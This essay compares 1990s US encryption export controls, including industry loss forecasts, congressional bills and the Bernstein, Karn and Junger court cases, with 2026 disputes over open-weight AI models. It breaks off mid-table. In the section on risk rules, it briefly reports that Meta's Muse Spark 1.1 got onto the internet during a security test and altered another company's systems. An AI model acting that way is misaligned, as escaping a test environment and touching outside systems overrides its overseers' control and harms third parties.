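When one country controls an export alone, its own companies bear most of the cost. American technology companies complained about this throughout the 1990s, and by 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the encryption controls. Technology companies are lobbying again in 2026, this time for open-weight models, but their interests are more divided than they were over encryption because several leading American AI companies sell hosted models that compete with open ones.

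### How the controls cost companies money

A company that wanted to sell strong encryption at home and still export had to build, test and support two versions of its product. Many sold one weak version everywhere, which was cheaper but gave them less to offer. Separate versions also inconvenienced customers. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of the controls included American businesses that wanted to use the same systems with foreign clients as in their home offices. The government's 1995 market study found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software, according to a press release in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*.

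Foreign buyers could read a product's key length in an advertisement but had little way to check the rest of its encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) told Congress in early 1999 that few if any customers evaluated a product's cryptography before buying it. They chose by price, features and advertised strength, so a 40-bit American product looked worse than a foreign one that advertised DES, even if the foreign product implemented it poorly. Some foreign companies used the American rules in their marketing. Cybernetica, in Estonia, advertised "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions", according to a newspaper article in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), the record of a June 1999 hearing.

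Key recovery threatened to make the distrust worse. American companies feared that nobody would buy encryption if the US government could get the key, and a foreign bank could buy from a supplier that was not required to provide that access.

Licensing delays could also lose a sale that the government would eventually have approved, because foreign rivals could promise delivery with more confidence.

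Some of the work moved abroad. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Philip Zimmermann's company the year before, announced that it had arranged for a Swiss company to develop encryption software from specifications in one of his books. American rules barred Network Associates from helping foreigners develop encryption without a license, so it gave the Swiss programmers no technical assistance. A Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, warned that the policy was "exporting jobs rather than encryption technology".

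### What the companies expected to lose

The largest forecast for a single year came from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 big technology companies that included IBM and AT&T. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996), a mailing-list copy of a newspaper brief, reports the group's prediction that American companies would lose up to 30 percent of the $200 billion in computer systems they expected to sell in 2000, or $60 billion. Encryption was a small part of most computer systems, so a loss that size implies that many customers would have bought whole systems elsewhere because the encryption in American ones was too weak.

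In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute (ESI), a Washington think tank, forecast losses of $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) reports that Erik Olbeter, the forecast's main author, called it the first systematic calculation by an organization outside the high-tech industry. ESI counted lost encryption sales, slower growth in industries that relied on encryption, and savings that companies missed by staying off the internet. For example, if a manufacturer kept paying for private data lines because it didn't trust the internet with its orders, the extra expense would count as a loss even if no encryption company had lost a customer.

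ESI also estimated a loss of $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion for 1999 alone, according to FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, which argued against government coercion. FreedomWorks put the domestic market for encryption products at more than $1 billion, so most of the estimated loss was probably outside the encryption business. Such indirect losses are real but hard to estimate, which may explain why ESI's high figure was three and a half times its low one.

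Another of ESI's figures looks high beside a government estimate. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, circulated a news item reporting that a key escrow system would raise ESI's total from $96 billion to $140 billion, an increase of $44 billion, or $8.8 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that mandatory key escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year, although it may not have counted the same costs.

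Lost sales are also a poor measure of what a control costs the country, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explained in 2000. If a company loses a $1 million order, its programmers can do other work, and the economy loses only the difference in value between that work and the order. The service reported estimates of $500 million to $14 billion for the cost of all US export controls in recent years, excluding any effect on long-run growth. ESI's entire range for encryption in 1999 falls within those estimates.

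### What the license records can tell

The Bureau of Export Administration reported the value of encryption exports that companies asked permission to make. The last row includes more than eight months under the relaxed rules of January 2000.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1,753 | $2.0 billion | $2 million | $378 million |
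| 1999 | 1,749 | $3.7 billion | $13 million | $202 million |
| 2000 | 1,094 | $1.9 billion | $3 million | $160 million |

In fiscal 1999 the government denied or returned applications worth $215 million. ESI's low estimate for calendar 1999 was 13 times that amount. Some of the $215 million may not have been lost, because companies could correct and resubmit returned applications.

But the records leave out every sale for which nobody applied for a license, such as when a foreign bank bought from Germany's Brokat without asking an American company for a price. Actual losses could therefore have been far above $215 million, though the amount cannot be determined from the records. The records do show that licensed exports grew by 85 percent between fiscal 1998 and 1999, so the controls did not stop the business from expanding.

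The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) attributes the 37 percent fall in license applications in 2000 largely to more companies being able to use the license exception, so the lower value of approved licenses does not mean that exports fell. In the first eight and a half months of the new rules, the bureau reviewed 1,077 items with keys longer than 64 bits and classified 65 percent of them as eligible for retail treatment. American companies had many products with strong encryption that they wanted to sell abroad, though many may already have been on sale at home.

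The forecasts also assumed that the controls would stay, but the government relaxed them in January 2000, so nobody could find out whether most of the predicted losses would have happened. The Computer Systems Policy Project's $60 billion was a forecast for 2000. About four-fifths of ESI's five-year total was for 2000 to 2002, if its yearly and five-year figures count the same things and its figure for 1998 was no larger than its figure for 1999.

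BXA, which had its own reasons to play down the losses, told Congress in early 1999 that the industry's complaints did "not seem wholly valid" because American encryption dominated the world market. That was weak evidence against the complaints, since a company can dominate a market and still lose sales in it.

### The pressure reaches Congress

In March 1998, more than 100 companies and organizations formed Americans for Computer Privacy to lobby against encryption export controls and mandatory key recovery. Members included Microsoft, America Online, the National Rifle Association and the Law Enforcement Alliance of America. The industry was not fully united, since some members also belonged to the Key Recovery Alliance and were developing products that fit the government's policy. But hardware and software makers both wanted to sell the same products at home and abroad.

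Their main bill in the House was the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, sponsored by Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican. Five committees considered the version he introduced in 1997, and two of them amended it to keep or tighten the export controls. The full House never voted on it.

Goodlatte tried again in February 1999 with H.R. 850. It gained 257 cosponsors, or 59 percent of the House, including most of the leaders of both parties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill again went to five committees, which again produced conflicting versions.

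| House committee | Export controls | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | Looser | Barred the government from mandating key escrow for the public |
| Commerce | Looser | The same, but made it a crime not to decrypt data when a court ordered it |
| International Relations | Looser | The same as Judiciary, but required consultation with law enforcement before licensing exports to major drug-producing countries |
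| Armed Services | More power for the president to restrict exports | No criminal penalty for using encryption in a crime |
| Intelligence | More power for the president to restrict exports | Detailed criminal penalties, and money for the FBI's technical center |

All five versions had reached the Rules Committee, which decides the text the House will debate, by July 23. The committee took no further action. Most House members had endorsed Goodlatte's original bill, but that did not commit them to any of the rewritten versions. Four days later, Representative Porter Goss introduced the Intelligence Committee's version as a separate bill, and another offering tax incentives for developing key-recovery products.

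In the Senate, John McCain had changed his position. In 1997 he sponsored a bill that would have allowed exports of encryption stronger than 56 bits mainly if the product had key recovery. In April 1999 he, Conrad Burns, Ron Wyden and Patrick Leahy introduced S. 798, the PROTECT Act, which would have immediately freed exports of products with keys of up to 64 bits and let publicly traded companies and some other buyers receive stronger ones. By January 2002, the bill would also have let companies export products that used the 128-bit standard due to replace DES.

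Burns told the June hearing that the bill would also allow exports of any product that foreign products generally matched in strength. This would have restored a test that Clinton had suspended for encryption in 1996. At the same hearing, Senator John Kerry said he had supported a cautious policy because he hoped it would slow the spread of encryption and shape demand abroad, but he no longer believed that the United States could control the market alone. He cited the new survey of foreign products by Hoffman and colleagues. The Commerce Committee approved the bill on June 23, but the Senate took no further action.

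The Justice and Defense Departments opposed both bills, arguing that the existing restrictions kept encryption from dangerous groups. The NSA objected to any law that would let companies export without telling the government what they were selling and to whom. On September 16, before either chamber had voted, the administration announced that it would relax the controls.

Attorney General Janet Reno objected even then, according to CIOL's *Clinton does dramatic about-face on encryption exports*. But Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre endorsed the new policy, saying his department was the largest single user of computer networks and needed strong encryption itself. Observers told CIOL that industry pressure had begun to hurt the Democrats' prospects in the 2000 election. They also mentioned the bills in Congress and a May 1999 court decision against the controls.

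### Foreign customers after the June order

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, against two of Anthropic's hosted models gave foreign suppliers another chance to advertise their freedom from American rules. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes what followed. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day under a license with few restrictions, and promoted it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware anywhere. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana offered its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", much the same pitch that Cybernetica had used 27 years earlier.

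Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the three announcements as responses to the order. The order may well have prompted the marketing, but Zhipu could not have trained a model in a day, so it must have been preparing the release already. A better sign of lost trust is that Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised its customers around the world to use open-weight models, which nobody can remotely switch off once a customer has downloaded them, so that they could "control their fate".

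Customers had been moving to Chinese models before June. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models there in 2026. In October 2026, the three most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

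These figures overstate what American laboratories have lost. OpenRouter measures tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and customers use cheap models for jobs that need many tokens. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as the others, 61 percent of the tokens would bring in only about 14 percent of the revenue. OpenRouter's figures also exclude companies' direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody has yet measured how many customers left because of the June order, and Anthropic's models were back within three weeks.

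### American companies on Chinese models

The clearest evidence that American AI companies are losing customers comes from within the United States. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

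*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that all three companies use Chinese models in important products. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on computers in the United States. One supports an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main model, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only when an independent developer recognized the Moonshot model. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 running each of 25 families of Chinese models.

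The companies had ordinary commercial reasons. In an April letter, the House Homeland Security Committee quoted Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling Qwen "fast and cheap". The chairs' report found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year. In the latest independent ranking it cited, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon released a stronger American model, Ergo, 11 days after the report.

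These findings resemble the 1990s complaint that customers would buy a foreign substitute if American companies couldn't offer what they wanted. But the obstacle then was export rules, which kept Netscape from freely selling its browser with strong encryption abroad. The leading American laboratories face no rule against publishing their best models and choose to host them because they can charge for access. According to Sharma, they treat open models as a side project.

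The chairs compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. That equipment spread through American networks because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports this comparison. The company told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Customers who can switch that easily might come back if an American company offered a good, cheap open model.

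The chairs therefore want more American open-weight models. They recommend a national program to build them, and they urged the president to give developers of these models access to federal computing resources. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and some critical infrastructure. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

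American open-weight developers thus have support from lawmakers concerned with security that encryption companies largely lacked. In 1999 the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees wanted to strengthen the president's power over exports. In 2026 the two House chairs argue that a shortage of American open models is a security problem. Lawmakers might withdraw that support if an American developer released an open-weight model with serious hacking abilities. The chairs object to GLM-5.3 partly because anyone can strip its safeguards, and anyone could do the same to an American open-weight model.

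### The industry letter and its signers

The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out on July 24, 2026, while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Sharma reports that officials were weighing trade restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The letter asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", wherever they come from, though it doesn't mention China.

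Its commercial case focuses more on companies that use AI than on those that create it. Open weights let a startup build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. A company can also adapt the model to its own data and keep the result, instead of depending on one supplier. The signers also ask for computing power and training data for researchers and startups. Unlike the technology companies that lobbied in 1996, they do not estimate lost sales.

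The first version had 25 signers, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face, which runs the main repository of open models. More than 230 companies and organizations later joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not on the first list, though OpenAI signed later.

Many of the first signers make money when other people run models. Nvidia sells the chips, Dell sells servers, and Microsoft and IBM rent out computers. Replit and Perplexity build products on AI models, so they benefit when models are cheap. Sharma attributes Nvidia's enthusiasm simply to its interest in selling chips.

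MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the administration's decision to leave open models out of its voluntary safety reviews partly to the campaign. In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, hoping to discourage that use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

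### Where the companies' interests divide

In the 1990s, few American companies stood to sell more encryption because of export controls, except possibly those that had invested in key recovery. A ban on open weights, by contrast, could help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by removing a cheap alternative to their hosted models. This incentive is not evidence that any of them wants a ban. OpenAI has published open weights and signed the letter, and Amazon, whose cloud business sells access to hosted models, released Ergo.

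The division also affects who supplies the evidence. In the 1990s the warnings about encryption came mainly from the FBI and the NSA, and companies answered with studies they had sponsored. In 2026 one of the assessments that the House chairs relied on came from an American laboratory that competes with Zhipu. The assessment found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks. The laboratory's commercial interest doesn't make the finding wrong, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time.

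Among American AI companies, Anthropic's position most resembled that of a 1990s encryption exporter. A license requirement stopped its existing sales to foreign customers, and foreign competitors advertised that they faced no such requirement. The 1990s argument about lost sales therefore applies most directly to controls on hosted models.

Open-weight developers usually give their weights away, so a ban on publishing them would not cost them direct sales. If the government had refused a license for 10,000 copies of a $50 encryption program, the seller could have put the loss at $500,000. An American company barred from publishing weights would lose only the indirect benefits it hoped for, such as cloud customers or influence over technical standards. The indirect revenue can be substantial. Moonshot's income from paid access to its models has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3,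 whose license requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. But Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so an American laboratory can lose a customer without its Chinese rival gaining any revenue.

Nvidia could lose little from a ban on American open weights alone, since its customers could run Chinese models on its chips. That may change. In 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running the day it was released. Sharma notes that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days. If moving models became harder, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to defend American open weights.

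### Risk rules without a general ban

The industry letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that prohibition is the wrong response. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" because the arguments against a ban don't justify exempting open models from every safety requirement.

MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse Meta from testing 1.2 as thoroughly as 1.1.

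Testing an open model is useful even though users can remove its safeguards, because a test can also measure what the model can do without them. That information is most useful before the developer posts the weights, because it can't recall them afterward. MacCarthy responds to the common objection that testing removable safeguards is pointless by arguing that people can get around a closed model's safeguards too, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is only partly convincing, since the developer of a hosted model can monitor fine-tuning on its servers and cut off a customer.

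MacCarthy also accepts that reviews would have little force unless the government could ban models that fail them. He would enforce such bans through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, making the models harder for ordinary users to get. His proposal avoids a general ban but would still restrict the publication of particular models. It would be least effective against foreign users who already have copies or can download them from a site outside the United States. To address that, he proposes cooperation with other countries, especially China.

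Encryption companies accepted reviews in 2000, and according to the Bureau of Export Administration, American firms overwhelmingly supported the new system. But companies could normally start exporting to private buyers 30 days after submitting a product for review, whereas MacCarthy wants a review that a model can fail. Authors who published their source code did not need a review.

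## What the courts decided about encryption source code

While companies lobbied Congress to relax the encryption controls, three people challenged them in court. Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a disk of encryption programs. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish a program he had written, and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post several of his own for his students. All three argued that the First Amendment protected source code and that the government could not make them get a license before sharing it.

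Karn lost in a trial court. Bernstein and Junger won on appeal, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, withdrew its ruling for Bernstein within five months. The ruling for Junger stood, but the judges did not decide whether the license requirement was constitutional.

### Snuffle and the State Department

Bernstein wrote his program, Snuffle, partly to show that the export rules made no sense. They covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Programs use hash functions to check files for errors and to verify digital signatures. Bernstein had worked out how to build an encryption program around a hash function, so he thought it absurd to control encryption but not hash functions. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Snuffle's source code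 took up less than four printed pages and left out the hash function. It could not encrypt anything until a user supplied one and compiled the result.

In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish Snuffle. He sent an academic paper describing the method and two programs in C, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. Officials replied in August that Snuffle was a munition. He couldn't tell whether they meant the paper too, so in July 1993 he asked again about five items: the paper, the two programs, and two explanations in English, one of how to use Snuffle and one of how to program a computer to use it. In October 1993 the department told him all five were defense articles.

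Bernstein sued in February 1995. That June the department said its decisions had applied only to the two programs and the paper was not controlled, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996). Officials later added that he could publish or teach the English instructions, but would need a license if he exported them to help a foreigner operate encryption software. The judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, found it "disquieting" that the department had treated a paper as a defense article for nearly two years and reclassified it only after its author sued.

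### Three rulings by Judge Patel

In April 1996 Patel refused to dismiss the case, holding that source code was speech. She found "no meaningful difference" between high-level computer languages and "German or French" (quoted in Froomkin 1996). She wrote that code could be easy to compile and useful for encryption and still be speech, because it conveyed information to people who could read it.

In December she ruled that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone may speak or publish. She rejected most of Bernstein's other claims, including that the rules as a whole were too broad. By then Clinton had ordered encryption licensing moved to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein amended his complaint to also challenge the new rules.

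Judge Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the encryption export rules in August 1997, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. She was especially critical of the exemption for printed code. Government lawyers admitted that a reader could turn a printed program into a working one, but said this took a good deal of skill. Patel answered that the rules would then stop only inept foreigners, while those who posed a greater threat would make the effort. Officials could have met this objection by restricting books too, but that would have made the burden on speech much harder to deny.

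Not all of Bernstein's arguments succeeded. The export rules were then based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and he relied on that law's exemption for "informational materials", as Legion LegalTech did in 2026. Patel found that the exemption did not cover anything already under national security export controls, which included encryption.

Patel also wrote that "both parties exaggerate the debate needlessly". She thought Bernstein assumed that the consequences of speech stopped mattering once a court recognized it as speech, and that the government assumed it could separate what code did from what it expressed. The government could regulate encryption source code, but only within the limits of the First Amendment. Bernstein wanted an order blocking the rules nationwide, but Patel's order protected only him and people who used, discussed or published Snuffle. The courts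 suspended even that order while the government appealed.

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On May 6, 1999, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the opinion.

She first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing rules as a whole, known as a facial challenge, without first applying for a license and being refused. The Supreme Court had set out the test in a 1988 case about Lakewood, an Ohio city whose mayor decided which newspapers could put racks on public sidewalks. A facial challenge is possible if officials have wide power to favor some speakers over others and the rule is closely enough connected to expression. A building permit law fails the second part because a city would seldom have the chance to misuse it against a newspaper, such as one that wanted a new printing plant.

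The encryption rules let officials refuse a license whenever they thought an export was not "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and did not define those interests. Fletcher considered this standard little better than no limit. The government promised that officials would not discriminate against particular ideas, but she noted that people who need an official's favor may censor themselves even if the official never abuses the power. She cited the National Research Council's report that encryption vendors felt they had good reason to keep quiet about their complaints with the export process.

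The harder issue was whether source code counted as expression. Fletcher relied on declarations from programmers and cryptographers, including Harold Abelson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Abelson pointed out that the definition of a square root doesn't tell anyone how to find one. An ancient method for finding it is to guess, divide the number by the guess, average the guess and the result, and repeat. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142. Abelson wrote out the method in a few lines of Lisp, a programming language. A person who knows Lisp can learn the method from those lines, and a computer can run them.

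Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations. An encryption method can fail because of a small detail that an English description would leave out, and other researchers can compile the code to test the method. She did not think it mattered that Bernstein could have described Snuffle in English. She observed that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations or graphs, but that this would not justify requiring economists to get a license to publish equations or graphs.

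The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers communicate in code. It argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly, without telling the user anything, and that the rules targeted only this function. Fletcher gave two answers. The first was that source code can't control a computer until someone compiles it, and that programmers write it for people as well as for the compiler. The second, and more important, was that a text does not lose its protection because it also does something. Computers would soon respond to spoken commands, she wrote, and that would hardly give the government power to license speech. Her first answer is the weaker one, because compiling finished source code may take only a few keystrokes.

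The rules covered only exports, but that didn't help the government because Fletcher was concerned with Bernstein's right to speak, not foreigners' right to listen. The rules also affected what Bernstein could say within the US, since posting code online counted as an export.

### The Freedman safeguards

A prior restraint is not automatically unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before theaters could show them, the Supreme Court listed three safeguards that a licensing system needs. The panel compared the export rules with those safeguards.

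| Safeguard | Encryption export rules |
|---|---|
| Officials may hold up publication only for a short, fixed period | A 90-day limit, which no longer applied once officials referred an application to the president, and no firm limit on internal appeals |
| The speaker can get a prompt decision from a court | No court could review a final refusal |
| The censor must go to court to stop publication and must prove its case there | No such duty |

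The rules failed the first two requirements, and the panel did not rule on the third because Supreme Court justices had disagreed about whether every licensing system must meet it. These two failures, together with the officials' unlimited discretion, made the rules unconstitutional.

A government can fix all of these defects and still require licenses by listing specific grounds for refusal, setting firm deadlines and letting applicants go to court. If the US rules had done this, Bernstein would have had to argue that the government lacked a good enough reason to restrict Snuffle, a question the panel never considered.

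### What the panel left undecided

Fletcher emphasized that the ruling was narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," she wrote. "Much of it surely is not."

The panel protected Bernstein's C source code for Snuffle but expressed no view on object code, the compiled form of a program. Bernstein had not asked to publish any object code, and neither side had offered evidence about whether cryptographers use it to communicate. The panel also protected his English instructions, which translated the source code almost word for word, and considered them even closer to the core of what the First Amendment protects.

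The judges also did not decide whether the rules targeted the content of speech. Courts review such rules much more strictly. In comments that were not part of the holding, Fletcher said that to the extent the government was trying to stop the spread of scientific ideas and not just encryption products, its efforts seemed to strike at the heart of the First Amendment. She added that restrictions on encryption might violate its users' privacy rights.

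The panel never weighed the danger of encryption either. In 1971, when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, some Supreme Court justices suggested that it could block a publication that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Government lawyers did not argue that encryption source code met this standard. They argued that without the rules, foreign targets could hide their communications more easily, a more gradual harm. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of what judges would do if the government could prove that a particular file would cause a disaster.

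The judges upheld relief that was broader than their reasoning. They assumed that the Commerce Department would have kept its controls on object code and encryption hardware even if it had to drop those on source code. But the rules defined all of these together, and the judges refused to rewrite the rules line by line. They therefore left in place Patel's declaration against the encryption licensing rules generally, which barred the government from applying those rules to what Bernstein published.

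Judge Myron Bright cast the second vote. He agreed that programmers communicate in source code, but he also saw merit in the dissent's point that the code controls computers and in that respect has no First Amendment protection. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

### Judge Nelson's dissent

Judge Thomas G. Nelson thought his colleagues had mistaken an occasional use of source code for its purpose. Programmers write in languages such as C because writing in ones and zeros would be enormously difficult. Source code is therefore the tool they use to build an encryption machine, and most people value it because it keeps their messages secret. Few people can read code, and Nelson wrote that the overwhelming majority have no interest in discussing it or in any message it may contain.

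Nelson did not deny that Bernstein was communicating, but he objected to the facial challenge, which lets one person defeat a rule on behalf of everyone it covers. Judges had allowed such challenges only against rules aimed at speech or at conduct that people commonly use to express themselves, such as picketing. The Ninth Circuit had recently rejected one against a Seattle ordinance that banned sitting on certain sidewalks, since people can sit down as a protest but usually do it for other reasons. Nelson thought that people who export encryption code also usually do it for reasons other than expression.

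The design of the export rules supported Nelson. They covered encryption hardware as well as software but exempted printed code, whereas officials trying to suppress ideas about cryptography would have started with books and articles. Patel had treated the exemption for print as a sign that the rules were irrational, but Nelson took it as evidence that they were aimed at working tools.

Nelson would have sent the case back so that Patel could decide whether the rules were unconstitutional as applied to Bernstein, and he thought Bernstein might well win. His approach would have protected a professor publishing research, but not a company exporting the same kind of code as a product. It would also have left each researcher to sue separately and face years of uncertainty like Bernstein's.

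Fletcher replied that the government had offered no evidence that people rarely use source code to communicate, while Bernstein had offered a good deal of evidence that they often do. This answers Nelson only in part, because cryptographers could often share ideas in code even if most exports of code had some other purpose. But Nelson's description of a user who only wants secrecy fits compiled programs better than source code. Most people who bought encryption software in the 1990s got a compiled program and never saw the source, and those who wanted the source were more likely to be programmers.

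### How Bernstein's victory disappeared

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of 11 judges. On September 30, 1999, two weeks after the White House announced that it would relax the controls, the Ninth Circuit granted the request and withdrew the May opinion.

The larger panel never heard the case. After the January 2000 rule freed public source code from licensing, Bernstein asked the appeals court to send the case back to Patel so that she could consider the change, according to EFF's index of the case documents. The court did so on April 11, 2000.

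Bernstein thought the new rule was still unconstitutional. McCullagh (2003), in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, quotes a letter in which Bernstein's lawyers objected that authors had to notify the Commerce Department and the NSA when they posted source code online, but not when they printed it. Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002. The government's lawyers replied that he was relying on his own literal reading of the rules and ignoring how the Commerce Department applied them.

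At a hearing that October, the Justice Department's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, told Patel that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. He said that officials did not want researchers working together at a conference to have to send an email whenever they changed an algorithm, and that neither commercial book publishers nor people who published code in assembly language needed licenses. The assembly language concession was significant because each line usually stands for one processor instruction, which makes it about as close to object code as readable text gets. But Coppolino was giving an assurance in court, not changing the rules.

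Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, quotes her as writing that he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". He said he hoped the government would keep its promises and leave him alone, and that he would be back if it didn't.

Patel dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003, leaving the rules in force, because she saw no immediate threat that the government would use them against him. Sources differ on the legal ground and the date. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that she gave judgment for the government on July 8 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning that he had not shown an injury a court could remedy. Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, gives the reason as ripeness, meaning that the dispute was not yet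 concrete enough to decide. McCullagh dates the dismissal to October 15, possibly because Bernstein announced it that day. Some accounts say that the government settled, but Bernstein, McCullagh and the Clearinghouse don't mention a settlement, and the Clearinghouse lists the government as the winner.

### Karn's book and disk

Karn's case was about a disk of source code that the government already let him export in print. In 1994 the State Department told him that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption programs. When he asked about a disk containing the same programs, the department said that the disk needed a license because each program was in its own file, ready to compile.

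Karn sued in Washington and lost in March 1996, a few weeks before Patel's first ruling for Bernstein. Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code on the disk. He held that the government was controlling the disk because it would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to encrypt, not because of any idea it expressed, and that the restriction was narrow enough to be lawful. He left it to the president and Congress to judge whether the spread of encryption would harm the country.

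Richey and Patel disagreed about the distinction between print and disk. Richey thought it was justified because a disk saved foreigners the work of typing or scanning the code. Patel asked whether the rule would stop the people the government was worried about. In January 1997 the appeals court in Washington sent Karn's case back without ruling on his First Amendment claim, because the Commerce Department had taken over the controls.

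### Junger v. Daley

Junger also lost in the trial court. In 1998 Judge James Gwin of Ohio held that encryption source code was too functional to have First Amendment protection, comparing it to encryption hardware. Nelson quoted this decision at length in his dissent the following year.

On April 4, 2000, the Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed Gwin. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The Supreme Court had protected Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse, so expression did not have to convey a clear message. The judges held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. They did not limit this protection to encryption or academic research.

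The Sixth Circuit considered what source code does when deciding how much regulation the government could justify, whereas Gwin had considered it when deciding whether code had any protection at all. Martin pointed to intermediate scrutiny, the test for rules that burden speech incidentally. The government would have to show that it had an important interest, that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural", and that its rule would reduce them directly and materially. He added that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech.

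Intermediate scrutiny is less favorable to publishers than Fletcher's approach. She struck down the licensing system because of how officials ran it, regardless of how dangerous encryption might be. Under intermediate scrutiny, the danger is central, and a government with good evidence of harm could win.

The Sixth Circuit didn't apply the test. It found that the evidence so far did not settle whether national security should prevail over the free exchange of encryption code. By then the January 2000 rule had changed the regulations Junger was challenging, so the judges sent the case back for Gwin to decide whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge. One week later the Ninth Circuit sent Bernstein's case back too.

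Junger later wrote that his own case, not Bernstein's, had become the leading one. In a post copied in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, he describes his case as holding that "computer programs are speech". That goes slightly further than the decision, which was about source code.

### What was binding at the end of 2000

A federal appeals court's published decisions bind the trial courts in its own group of states. Judges elsewhere may follow them but do not have to. A trial judge's decision binds the parties but no other judge.

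| Ruling | Result | Force at the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, Washington trial court, 1996 | Upheld the controls | Persuasive only |
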